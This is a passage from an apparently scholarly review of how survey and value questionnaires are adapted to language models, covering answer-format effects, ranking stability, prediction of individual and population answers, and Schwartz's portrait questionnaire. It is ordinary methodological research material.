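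Another approach is to design the measurement for language models from the start. *Machine individuality* (2026) replaces questionnaire items with judgments of more than 100,000 words. Meyer and colleagues say the method distinguishes between what all models share, each model's tendency to answer in one direction, and its distinctive reactions to particular words. With so many judgments, the results depend much less on how someone worded a few statements. But the results have no direct counterpart in the original questionnaire, so a researcher comparing a model with the World Values Survey's respondents would still need the survey's own questions.

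## Does a model keep the same measured values when the format changes?

A model that tends to agree with statements may seem to hold different values on an agreement scale than when it chooses between options or writes its own answer. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* tests this with 158 Pew survey questions about gender. Each question appears in its original multiple-choice form, as agree/disagree items and as an open question, so the topic and most of the wording stay the same. Three small open-weight models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered every version ten times.

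### One survey question in three formats

To make the agree/disagree items, the researchers had a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, write one statement for each answer option except "Refused". For example, in a question about whether men or women in high political offices are better at being honest and ethical, the option "Men are better" became "Men in high political offices are better at being honest and ethical." Each item gives the original question, then the statement, then a request to rate agreement. The items resemble the value statements of Jiang and colleagues, except that the model being tested rates each statement separately.

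The researchers instructed Qwen to check its statements for grammar and faithfulness, but it still made mistakes, especially with options such as "None at all". They corrected these by hand and reviewed random samples of the rewritten items. Each statement came with scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, in both directions. For the open questions, Qwen matched each free answer to one of the original options.

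The table shows how far the models' answers were from those of the American public. A distance of 0 means identical distributions of answers, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Multiple choice | Agree/disagree | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Mistral's answers were the closest to the public's on multiple-choice questions and the furthest from them on the agreement scale. For Gemma it was the other way round. A researcher looking for the model that best matched public opinion would therefore have picked Mistral using the multiple-choice questions and Gemma using the agreement scale.

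The agreement scale brought all three models closer to the public, but part of this improvement comes from how the scores were calculated. The researchers averaged a model's agreement with each statement and then rescaled the averages to add up to 100%. For example, if the public splits 60%, 25% and 15% between "no difference", "women are better" and "men are better", a model that always picks "no difference" in the multiple-choice version is far from the public. When rating statements from 0 to 1, the same model might give "no difference" a 1 and each of the others 0.25. Rescaling turns these ratings into 67%, 17% and 17%, which is much closer to the public even though the model's opinion hasn't changed. The reversal between Mistral and Gemma may therefore partly reflect how evenly each model spreads its agreement.

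Scale length mattered too. Two-point scales matched the public much less well than longer ones, but going beyond four points made little difference.

The researchers also used 360 questions from a test of gender stereotypes. Half of these don't give enough information to answer, for example because either of two people could be the scientist, so the right response is that nobody can tell. On these questions, a score of +100 means that a model always picks the stereotypical person, and −100 means that it always picks the other. In multiple choice, Mistral scored 16.4, Llama 15.7 and Gemma 10.8. With open questions, the order reversed, and Gemma scored 9.2, Llama 7.9 and Mistral 1.4. Mistral's score fell because it almost always declined to pick anyone when it could answer in its own words.

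On the agreement scale, about a quarter of Gemma's ratings strongly favoured the stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled them out. The resulting average of −0.1 makes the model look unbiased. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since a model may disagree that David is the scientist because it thinks Sandra is, or because the text doesn't say.

These results show that a change of format alone can reverse a comparison between models. They come from three small models and one topic, so they can't show how large such effects are in current systems.

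### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations (models with fixed settings). The situations ranged from everyday dilemmas to conflicts over the use of AI, and each came with two or five ready-made responses. The models rated each response separately, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answer without seeing any options. Scoring software estimated which of Schwartz's ten values each response supported, producing a ranking of the values for each model on each task.

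In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but rejected that response in all eight paired comparisons that included it. When it answered freely, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. Across all the situations, its top two values were stimulation and benevolence when it rated responses, self-direction and benevolence when it chose between them, and security and achievement when it answered freely.

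The table gives the median rank correlation between tasks for the 17 configurations with complete data. The last column converts each correlation into the typical (root-mean-square) number of places a value moves between rankings. With ten values, this is the square root of 16.5 × (1 − the correlation), so two unrelated rankings would differ by about four places.

| Tasks compared | Median rank correlation | Typical move of a value |
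|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | 2.1 places |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 | 2.9 places |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 | 3.1 places |

A value that ranks second in a model's ratings could easily rank fifth in its free answers. The models also completed Schwartz's 40-portrait questionnaire, and its rankings had almost no relation to those from the free answers. The median correlation was 0.04 in the 14 configurations where the researchers could calculate it. But the portraits and the situations differ in content as well as format, so we can't attribute the weak correlation to format alone.

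Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring software. The main program detected a value in only 53% of the free answers, while another detected several values in 96% of them. When three people labelled 200 free answers, they agreed only moderately about which values were present. Chetvergov and colleagues had set minimum coverage standards for concluding that two tasks give the same value profile. No configuration met those standards, so they treat the correlations as exploratory.

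The higher correlation between ratings and choices may also somewhat overstate the model's consistency, because both tasks use the same ready-made responses. If those responses express benevolence more often than power, benevolence could rank above power in both tasks regardless of the model's values.

Comparing the model's ratings with its choices directly, without the scoring software, gives firmer evidence. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties in the ratings as half. Chance would be 50%. The link between ratings and choices was positive in all 17 configurations and in all four collections of situations, although only ten configurations passed every check for reliability and coverage. Ratings therefore predict choices, but with many exceptions.

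The free answers weren't arbitrary either. When a model later had to choose between its own answer and a ready-made one, it usually chose its own, even when their order was reversed. This held in all 17 configurations that met the test's standards. But a model may prefer its own writing style, so the result doesn't show that the same values lie behind its answers and its ratings.

### Descriptions of behaviour and choices in scenarios

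If two formats measure the same construct, models that score high in one should tend to score high in the other. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found no such tendency. His questionnaire covers 12 ways chatbots differ, such as how much they hedge, how readily they refuse requests and how much unrequested detail they add. These are habits rather than values, but he measured each in two formats that researchers also use for values.

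For each habit, the models rated their agreement with 20 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". They also read five scenarios and, for each, chose from four replies the one they would be most likely to give. Contreras repeated every item 30 times. The average correlation between the two formats was −0.07, so models that described themselves as more cautious or wordy were generally no more likely to pick the cautious or wordy reply.

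About half of the statements were reverse-keyed, which should remove most of the effect of agreeing too readily. Each habit had only five scenarios, so random error from the wording of individual scenarios could have weakened the correlations. The 12 habits may also have been poor groupings. When Contreras analysed the statements statistically, they formed five groups that cut across the original 12, and one of the new groups included statements from 11 of the habits. If the statements about a habit don't measure one thing, no scenario score can match them well.

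The five new groups were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but they still predicted little about behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but the models' descriptions of their own wordiness hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

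Unreliable human ratings can't fully explain this. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of roughly 0.55 to 0.78, and they agreed fairly well with separate ratings by three language models. With 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, but consistently strong correlations would have been visible.

### Smaller changes to World Values Survey questions

Scores can also change when the task stays the same. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models World Values Survey questions with ten kinds of change to the wording and answer options. In more than 167,000 simulated interviews, every model favoured whichever option came last, though to different degrees. Larger models were generally more robust, but all the models remained sensitive to paraphrasing and to several changes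 at once.

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that the models partly share human response biases. The models' preference for the last option, for example, matches human behaviour only in part. People tend to favour later options when they hear a list and earlier ones when they read it, according to survey research that Didenko and colleagues summarise. The models were given the list in writing but favoured the last option, as listeners tend to. A correction developed for printed questionnaires could make such a bias worse.

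How a model produces its answer also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compares models with World Values Survey respondents from five countries. The results changed significantly when the models reasoned before answering and when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) were less concerned about similar changes. They put each World Values Survey question to six older models in eight versions that varied the wording and the order of the parts. On 95.5% of questions, more than half of the eight answers fell on the same option or on neighbouring ones, so the researchers averaged the eight. Random answers can easily pass this test on a short scale. With four options, more than half of eight random answers would fall on two neighbouring options about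 83% of the time. The same result on a ten-point scale would be much stronger evidence of consistency.

### Evidence that answers and rankings hold

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, made a stronger case for consistency. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on over 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They read all the English paraphrases and removed the three that changed the meaning. The tested models answered in multiple-choice form and in free text, and another model judged whether each free-text answer supported or opposed the topic.

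Large models (at least 34 billion parameters) were fairly consistent across paraphrases, translations, and the multiple-choice and free-text formats, though generally a little less consistent in free text. On average, they were also fairly consistent across related questions about the same topic. On the measure of inconsistency used, 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete switch between supporting and opposing. Llama 3 averaged 0.19 on related questions about controversial American topics, while the 84 people who answered such questions averaged 0.29.

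The comparison with people favours the models, though. Moore and colleagues used the probability a model assigned to each option, but counted a person's answer as 100% for the option they chose. A model whose support falls from 55% to 45% has changed its preferred answer but gets a low inconsistency score, while a person who changes from yes to no gets the maximum inconsistency score. There can also be good reasons to answer related questions differently. For example, someone may oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

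Consistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to a complete switch, and 0 on women's rights. A model therefore looks more stable on questions where nearly everyone agrees than on questions that divide people.

Moore and colleagues mainly measured which side a model took, so their result is compatible with the large shifts in other experiments. A model can support women's rights in every format while its ratings move from "agree" to "strongly agree". That would change its distance from national survey results and could change its position relative to other models.

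Didenko and colleagues looked at those relative positions. In their benchmark, a model's score is the share of dilemmas in which it chooses the secular option over the religious one, or the emancipative option over the obedient one. The 224 dilemmas cover seven topics and put the model in four roles: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging what somebody else did.

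Scores depended heavily on the model's role. Across the 20 models, the average share of secular or emancipative choices was 57% when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged someone else. The average also ranged from 55% on scientific topics to 76% on family topics. The table gives the average rank correlation between conditions, which measures how closely the order of the models in one condition matched their order in another.

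| What changed | Emancipative choices | Secular choices |
|---|---|---|
| Role, 20 models | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic, 20 models | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian, 11 models | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Randomness setting, 11 models | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All of these are better than chance, but 0.35 is a weak correlation. Each role has its own dilemmas, which limits the correlation between roles even for perfectly stable models. Didenko and colleagues estimated this limit by shuffling dilemmas between roles, and found it to be about 0.80 for emancipative choices and 0.56 for secular ones. The observed correlations are 82% and 62% of those limits.

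Rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. Some models in the middle moved a long way when their role changed. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on emancipative choices, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went from 4th to 18th on secular choices.

However, this benchmark didn't vary the answer format. Every question used the same prompt template and offered two options in a fixed order. The option that counted towards the score came second in 91.5% of the dilemmas where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tends to choose the second option regardless of content would score high in every role, topic and language, and its rank would look stable for that reason. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they kept no record of the pilot's size or the models it used.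 They plan to repeat part of the test with the options reversed.

### How scores can shift while ranks stay the same

Take four invented models that answer the same dilemmas in two formats. The figures are the share of secular choices.

| Model | Format 1 | Format 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 58% | −22 |
| Q | 62% | 39% | −23 |
| R | 60% | 43% | −17 |
| S | 40% | 20% | −20 |

Every score falls by about 20 points from format 1 to format 2, but P still ranks first and S last. Only Q and R, which were almost level, change places, so the rank correlation is 0.80. P is more secular than S in both formats, but three of the four models usually choose the secular option only in format 1.

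We can write a model's score in a format as the sum of three parts:

score = v + s + d

Here v is the model's typical score, s is the shift that the format causes in all models, and d is the extra shift that it causes in this particular model. When we subtract one model's score from another's in the same format, s disappears. The difference is

(v₁ − v₂) + (d₁ − d₂)

Two models therefore keep their order as long as the difference between their extra shifts doesn't cancel or reverse the gap between their typical scores. The common shift s doesn't affect the order, whatever its size, unless scores reach the end of the scale. It works like the changed intercept of a mistranslated survey question.

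How stable the whole ranking is also depends on how different the models are. If the extra shifts vary equally in both formats and are unrelated to each other and to the typical scores, then

correlation between formats = variance of v / (variance of v + variance of d)

Suppose the extra shifts have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The correlation is 64 / (64 + 16) = 0.80 if the models' typical scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, but only 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.20 if that standard deviation is 2 points. The format affects individual models just as strongly in both cases, but in the second their typical scores are too close together for their order to stay the same.

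Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar figures, partly because the gaps between models' scores differed. Didenko and colleagues describe a study in which Trhlik and colleagues measured emotions and personality traits in the writing of nine models in five settings. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Trhlik and colleagues concluded that the rankings depended on the setting. On the same scale, agreement between roles in the dilemmas was 0.74 for emancipative choices and 0.51 for secular ones, and Didenko and colleagues concluded that the order held. The models in the earlier study were typically less than a percentage point apart, whereas scores in the dilemmas ranged from 55% to 84%. The order in the dilemmas became less stable when Didenko and colleagues kept only the 11 models with the most complete data, whose scores were closer together.

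A stable ranking supports claims that one model scores higher than another if the gap between them is large compared with their extra shifts. It doesn't support claims about how often a model chooses the secular option, or that the model is as secular as the people of a particular country. It also doesn't show that values produced the ranking, because models that agree too readily would also keep their high positions from one set of forward-keyed statements to the next. Meyer and colleagues found this kind of agreement bias.

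The correlations from Chetvergov and colleagues concern a different kind of rank, the order of ten values within one model. If that order is stable, a researcher can say that a model ranks benevolence above power, but not that it gives benevolence more weight than another model does. Conversely, a set of models could stay in the same order by benevolence score in two formats even if the change of format moved benevolence from first to fifth place within each model.

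Claims about scores themselves require stable scores, and some models' scores are much more stable than others'. Across the four roles, the scores of Mistral Medium 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by no more than 12 percentage points on either scale. Those of A-vibe, another Russian model, varied by 39 points on emancipative choices and 50 on secular ones. A single percentage describes each of the first three models reasonably well across those roles, but A-vibe's figure depends mostly on which roles the benchmark includes. All of these figures come from choices between two options, so they don't show whether the three steadier models would get similar scores from ratings or free answers.

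## Can a model's answers to rewritten items be compared with human answers to the originals?

Whether the answers can be compared depends on what a researcher wants to learn, because each use needs a different kind of equivalence between the original item and the rewritten one. Some researchers want to predict what one person said in the survey. Others want to reproduce a whole population's response percentages. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tests whether naming a country moves GPT-5.4 and three other models towards that country's answers on 101 World Values Survey questions. Others want to describe the model's own values, and *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compares ways of doing this with 206 questions from the same survey.

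| Use | What the researcher compares | What has to be true of the new item |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's choice and one person's recorded answer | Each sentence stands for the right original option, and the model reads it that way |
| Matching | The model's answers and a population's answers | People would answer the new item in the same proportions as the original |
| Description | The model's score and human scores | Both items measure the same value, in models as well as in people |

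Prediction needs the least. A sentence can work as a label for an answer option even if it would be a poor survey question.

### Predicting one person's answers

In IndieValueCatalog, the correct answer is a sentence the respondent never saw. Suppose one in ten respondents, given the four sentences for Q131, would pick one that doesn't match their recorded answer. A model that perfectly predicted every respondent's choice of sentence would then score only 90%.

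Jiang and colleagues tested models' predictions about 800 people from around the world. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the polar statements and for the more detailed refined statements.

| Method | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
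| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, given demographic facts only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 statements about a person, GPT-4o did slightly worse on polar items than a method that always picks the most common answer worldwide, and 13 points worse on refined items. Oddly, it did worse on refined items with the 200 statements than with only demographic facts.

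The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the majority guess uses the answers of about 92,000 other respondents. The majority guess also only counts how often each answer occurs, so unlike a language model, it can't be misled by a sentence such as "I attend religious services less often". GPT-4o may therefore do worse partly because the questions were converted into statements.

The trained Llama model's high score shows that the sentences contain enough information for much better predictions. But the sentences may still be unclear, because training can teach a model what an ambiguous sentence means in this benchmark.

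### Why merged answers look easier to predict

Merging answers makes a lucky guess more likely and hides mistakes of degree. Among the Americans who answered Q131 in 2017, 12% felt very secure and 53% quite secure. On the refined statements, a model that always picked "very secure" would be right 12% of the time, and one that always picked "quite secure" 53% of the time. On the polar statements, which merge the two answers, both models would be right 65% of the time.

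Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. It beat random guessing by 18 points on polar items but by only 8 on refined ones, whereas the majority guess beat random guessing by 20 points on polar items and 21 on refined ones. GPT-4o could often predict which side a person would take, but it was much worse at predicting how strongly.

Jiang and colleagues also trained one Llama model only on polar questions and another only on refined questions. Both got about 73% of the polar items right. On the refined items, the model trained on refined questions scored 59.9%, while the one trained on polar questions scored 44.1%, which is worse than guessing the majority answer. Testing the models only on the polar items, which merge answers, would have missed this difference.

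### Later prediction results

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but later studies have found similar difficulties. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) converted 226 World Values Survey items in the same way, nearly all of them into two opposing statements, and tested predictions for 848 people in the United States and Britain. Given about 130 of a person's answers, Llama 3 8B predicted 62% of the others correctly, whereas always choosing the most common answer was right 73% of the time.

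Xu and colleagues also gave the model another person's answers instead of the respondent's own. Its accuracy fell by less than two points, to 60%, so most of its correct predictions didn't depend on whose answers it was given. When a respondent disagreed with the majority, the model was right only 16% of the time.

A much smaller model trained on other respondents' answers reached 79% accuracy with information about the person and 73% without it. On questions that divided people, the same information raised its accuracy from 59% to 71%. A method can therefore score well overall mainly because most people agree on many of the questions.

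In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fill in the original questionnaire instead of choosing among statements. For each of 480 people, the model read a description of their values in 12 areas and predicted their answers in a thirteenth. It got 52.1% right when the description consisted of rewritten statements from IndieValueCatalog and 57.4% when it was a portrait that a model had written from the same answers. Descriptions that listed the original questions and answers gave 53.0% in a subset of 60 people, so converting them into statements had no clear advantage.

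These percentages aren't comparable with GPT-4o's, because Wang and colleagues counted any answer within the right range of the scale as correct. Even with this lenient scoring, the rewriting lost some information. When the written portraits covered all 13 areas, the model could recover 91% of the person's original answers, but only 78% of those on economic values. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to convey an exact position on a numerical scale in a written portrait.

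Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. A fair test of those models would need to include the majority guess and report the refined statements separately.

### Matching a population

A model can match the percentages of a population that gave each answer without being able to predict how any individual answered. If a researcher shuffled all the answers to a survey question among the respondents, the percentages would stay the same, but the answers would no longer be related to the people they were assigned to.

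*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between a language model's simulated answers to the European Social Survey and real people's answers. Within a country, the average correlation between the two was 0.027. A simple statistical model fitted to the real answers, using age, gender, education, income and left-right position, typically reached 0.21. On how people felt about their household income, the statistical model reached 0.47, while the language model's correlation was slightly negative.

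A model's answers can closely match human answers on every question and still relate to one another very differently. Libovický tested this in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 143 World Values Survey questions. To reduce refusals, he left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and made the others impersonal. For example, he changed "your life" to "human life", so the models rated how important family is in human life.

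The impersonal version is a different question from the one people answered. A man who hasn't spoken to his relatives for years may say that family is unimportant in his life and still consider it very important in human life. People would probably agree with each other more if they answered the impersonal version.

To compare averages, Libovický rescaled every answer from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's average and a country's average on each question, and took the mean. The result for Mistral 7B and the United States was 0.022, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 15% of the scale. The same calculation gave 0.009 for the United States and Britain, and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. By this measure, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other.

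He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated, across people in each country and across repeated runs of each model. He summarised the difference between two sets of correlations as a single number, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries but was 1.62 between Mistral and the United States. Mistral's correlations were also stronger overall than people's, at 2.80 on a measure where people scored about 1.66.

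An invented example shows how both results can be true. Half of a population says that religion is important, and half says that mothers of young children should stay at home. Of those who say religion is important, 60% also say mothers should stay at home, so the correlation between the two answers is 0.2. A model also gives each answer in half of its runs, but it always gives both or neither. Its averages match the population's exactly, but its correlation is 1. The model's answers would represent a society divided into two camps, although 40% of the population holds one of the views without the other.

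The impersonal wording may have contributed to this, but Libovický didn't also test the models with the original wording, so the effect of the change is unknown. The survey procedure could also matter, because each run was one long conversation, and a model that can see its earlier answers may give answers consistent with them or keep choosing high numbers. Repeated runs of one model also aren't equivalent to answers from different people.

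The close match on averages also depended on how the model's answers were chosen. When Mistral always gave its most probable answer instead of a randomly sampled one, its difference from the United States rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is larger than the difference between Americans and Iranians. Across models and settings, those that matched the averages better tended to match the correlations worse.

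### Rewording questions to get less desirable answers

Some researchers reword questions to bring a model's answers closer to people's. People tend to give survey answers that others would approve of, a tendency called social desirability bias, and language models can do this even more. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tried to reduce this bias in models' answers to ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Study in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. Three models answered as 5,441 simulated people, each with a race, age, gender, political party and four other attributes.

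Chapala and colleagues mainly changed the questions to refer to the simulated person in the third person. Instead of asking "Do you favor" more spending on health insurance, they asked how "this respondent" would assess it. On four questions, they also made the wording more neutral or changed the answer labels.

The table gives two measures, averaged over the nine questions that had an approved answer. The first is the distance between the distributions of the model's and people's answers, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. The second is the desirability gap, which is how much more or less the model leans towards the approved answer than people do. The averages ignore the direction of this gap.

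| Model | Distance, original wording | Change | Desirability gap, original wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | −0.026 | 0.314 | −0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.141 | +0.005 | 0.178 | +0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.078 | −0.019 | 0.198 | −0.050 |

The rewording helped two of the three models, but the effects varied so much between questions that only the reduction in Llama 3.1 8B's gap was statistically clear. Using the third person without the other changes worked more reliably, clearly reducing both measures for Llama 3.1 8B and the gap for GPT-4.1 mini.

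The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. On income inequality, GPT-4.1 mini leaned less towards the approved answer after the rewording, but its distribution of answers moved further from people's. Chapala and colleagues therefore counted a change as a reduction in bias only if the model had leaned too far towards the approved answer before the rewording and both measures improved. Of the ten World Values Survey questions they tested in the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, only two met this standard in all three countries.

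Other changes backfired. Telling the models that nobody would judge their answers, a common way to encourage honesty in people, made GPT-4.1 mini lean further towards the approved answers. Reversing a question about gender roles made all three models much worse. The original described a man working while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed version described both sharing the two jobs. Someone could easily approve of both arrangements, so the new item wasn't the opposite of the old one.

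On every question with an approved answer, left-leaning people were more likely to give that answer. A smaller gap could therefore mean that approval had less influence on the model's answers or that those answers had moved to the political right.

### Better predictions with a worse distribution

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) looked at both predictions for individuals and the overall distribution of answers. They had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict how 340 Americans answered two questions, one about whether vaccines are safe and one about their confidence in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. The prompts differed mainly in how they presented the person. Some used casual sentences and others a formal survey record, and the person's political party came at the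 beginning, in the middle or at the end.

Agreement with individuals rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but only seven of the increases remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Most of the changes also moved the distribution of the models' answers closer to that of people's real answers. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on government oversight, where the formal prompt improved agreement with individuals but moved the distribution further away.

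For example, suppose five of ten people say yes and five say no. With one prompt, a model predicts five of each but gets only six people right. With another, it predicts seven yeses and three noes and gets eight right. The second prompt is better for predicting individuals, but a pollster using it would report 70% support instead of 50%.

Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement Huang and Lee used, can also rise without the errors getting smaller. It compares a model's errors with those expected by chance, given how spread out its predictions are. In eight of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, the average squared error rose too, so the increase in kappa came from a change in the spread or average of the predictions.

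In a follow-up experiment, most of the gain in agreement came from presenting the person's attributes as a list, and the more formal wording made little difference. Researchers who rewrite the items and reorganise the prompt at the same time could therefore attribute an improvement to the new items when it came from the new prompt layout.

The results also show how leaving out an answer option can create a better match. On vaccine safety, 70% of people agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4 mini predicted that everyone would agree, an error of 30 percentage points. If a researcher dropped the neutral option and the people who chose it, 95% of the remaining people would agree and the error would shrink to 5 points, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

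### Does a closer match mean better measurement?

Suppose a researcher rewrites Q131 as a stronger statement, such as "I always feel secure these days", and the model's answers now match the survey. The invented figures below give the percentage of answers that count as secure.

| Respondent | Original item | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 50% |
| Model | 75% | 65% |

The researcher sees that 65% of people felt secure on the original item and that the model gives 65% on the new one. It looks like a perfect match. But the model was 10 points too high on the original item and is 15 points too high on the new one. The match is a coincidence of two differences that cancel out:

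model on new item − people on original = (model on new item − people on new item) + (people on new item − people on original)

0 = 15 + (−15)

The researcher can't see this without knowing how people would answer the new item. Chapala and colleagues had three of the four figures. They gave the models both versions but never gave people the reworded questions, which they acknowledge are "a different instrument". Libovický had only two, people's answers to the original questions and the models' answers to the impersonal ones.

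This matters because people often answer the two versions differently. The 21-point gap between answers to the "forbid" and "not allow" wordings in 1940 is larger than many of the differences researchers try to remove by rewording a prompt.

The more wordings a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will come close to the survey results by luck. If the researcher tests 20 and keeps the closest, that wording will probably look better than it is. Huang and Lee give the same warning about their best prompts, which they chose using the same 340 people. A fairer test uses questions or people that were not used to choose the wording.

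Chapala and colleagues did part of such a test with GPT-4.1 mini and the 2024 election study. On four of the eight questions that appeared in both years, including climate change and gay marriage, the rewording again improved both measures. On three others, it did not reduce the distance in either year. This is decent evidence that the effect is real and will recur, but that could be because the new prompt gives better forecasts, even if it measures something different.

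If a pollster only wants to predict how people would answer an existing survey question, the rewritten item doesn't need to mean the same as the original, as long as the forecasts are accurate for new people and new questions. The pollster should then judge the whole prompt, including the description of the person. In GPT-4.1 mini, removing that description raised the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers from 0.09 to 0.27, a much larger change than any caused by the third-person wording.

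A closer match is much weaker evidence about the model's own values. A model need not have the same values as the average American, so a match with Americans doesn't show whether we have measured the model correctly. The third-person wording may even make this harder to determine. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the wording could work by making the question seem less like an evaluation, by reducing the model's tendency to agree with the user, or by changing its task from playing a person to predicting how a population would answer. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

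If the last explanation is right, the two wordings measure different things. Suppose a model's answers favor admitting more refugees when a researcher asks it directly, but are close to the American average when the researcher asks what a respondent would say. The second set is more useful for estimating American opinion. But if the model will advise people on refugee policy, its direct answers may better predict what it will tell them, even though they match the survey less well.

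## How can a rewritten questionnaire be shown to measure the same values?

Schwartz rewrote his own value questionnaire and then tested the new version almost from scratch. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 phrases, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)", from −1 to 7 by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. In the newer Portrait Values Questionnaire, they judge how much another person is like them. Schwartz wanted to measure the same ten values, but he changed the task, most of the wording and the answer scale, which is a bigger change than turning a survey question into a statement.

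### From abstract values to portraits

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, explains that people with little schooling struggled with the older survey. They found it hard to express their own values as numbers, and few people think much about what is important to them. People are more used to comparing themselves with others. The older survey was also too long for the European Social Survey, for which he wrote this proposal.

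He and his team based the portraits partly on the definitions of the values and partly on the old phrases. "Pleasure", for example, became "It is important to him to do things that give him pleasure." They simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every portrait. One-sentence portraits didn't seem like real people to respondents, and some two-sentence portraits seemed to contradict themselves, so the team revised those until hardly anyone complained. The questionnaire has respondents compare the portrait to themselves ("How much like you is this person?") rather than themselves to the portrait, because people who start from themselves may think of all the traits the portrait leaves out and overlook a similarity in values.

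Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001), in *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, tried the portraits on representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and on 200 students in Israel. The Israeli students completed both instruments. The table gives the correlations between the two, adjusted for how high each student's ratings were overall. For comparison, the last column shows how consistent Israeli students' answers to the portraits were when they answered them twice, two weeks apart.

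| Value | Portraits and older survey | Portraits, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Security | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Tradition | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Benevolence | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Universalism | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Self-direction | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stimulation | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Achievement | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart in the other instrument than with any of that instrument's other values. This is good evidence that the ten value names mean roughly the same things in both. But many students ranked differently on the two instruments. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 65% of the students in the top half for conformity on one instrument would also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. For stimulation the figure is 75%.

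Self-direction and stimulation scores correlated across the two questionnaires nearly as strongly as the portraits' own stability allows, but hedonism scores did not. The older survey's hedonism scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76, so random error in the two instruments would allow a correlation of about √(0.84 × 0.76) = 0.80, but the actual correlation was 0.50. Perhaps seeing oneself in a man who likes to "spoil" himself is only partly the same as valuing pleasure in the abstract.

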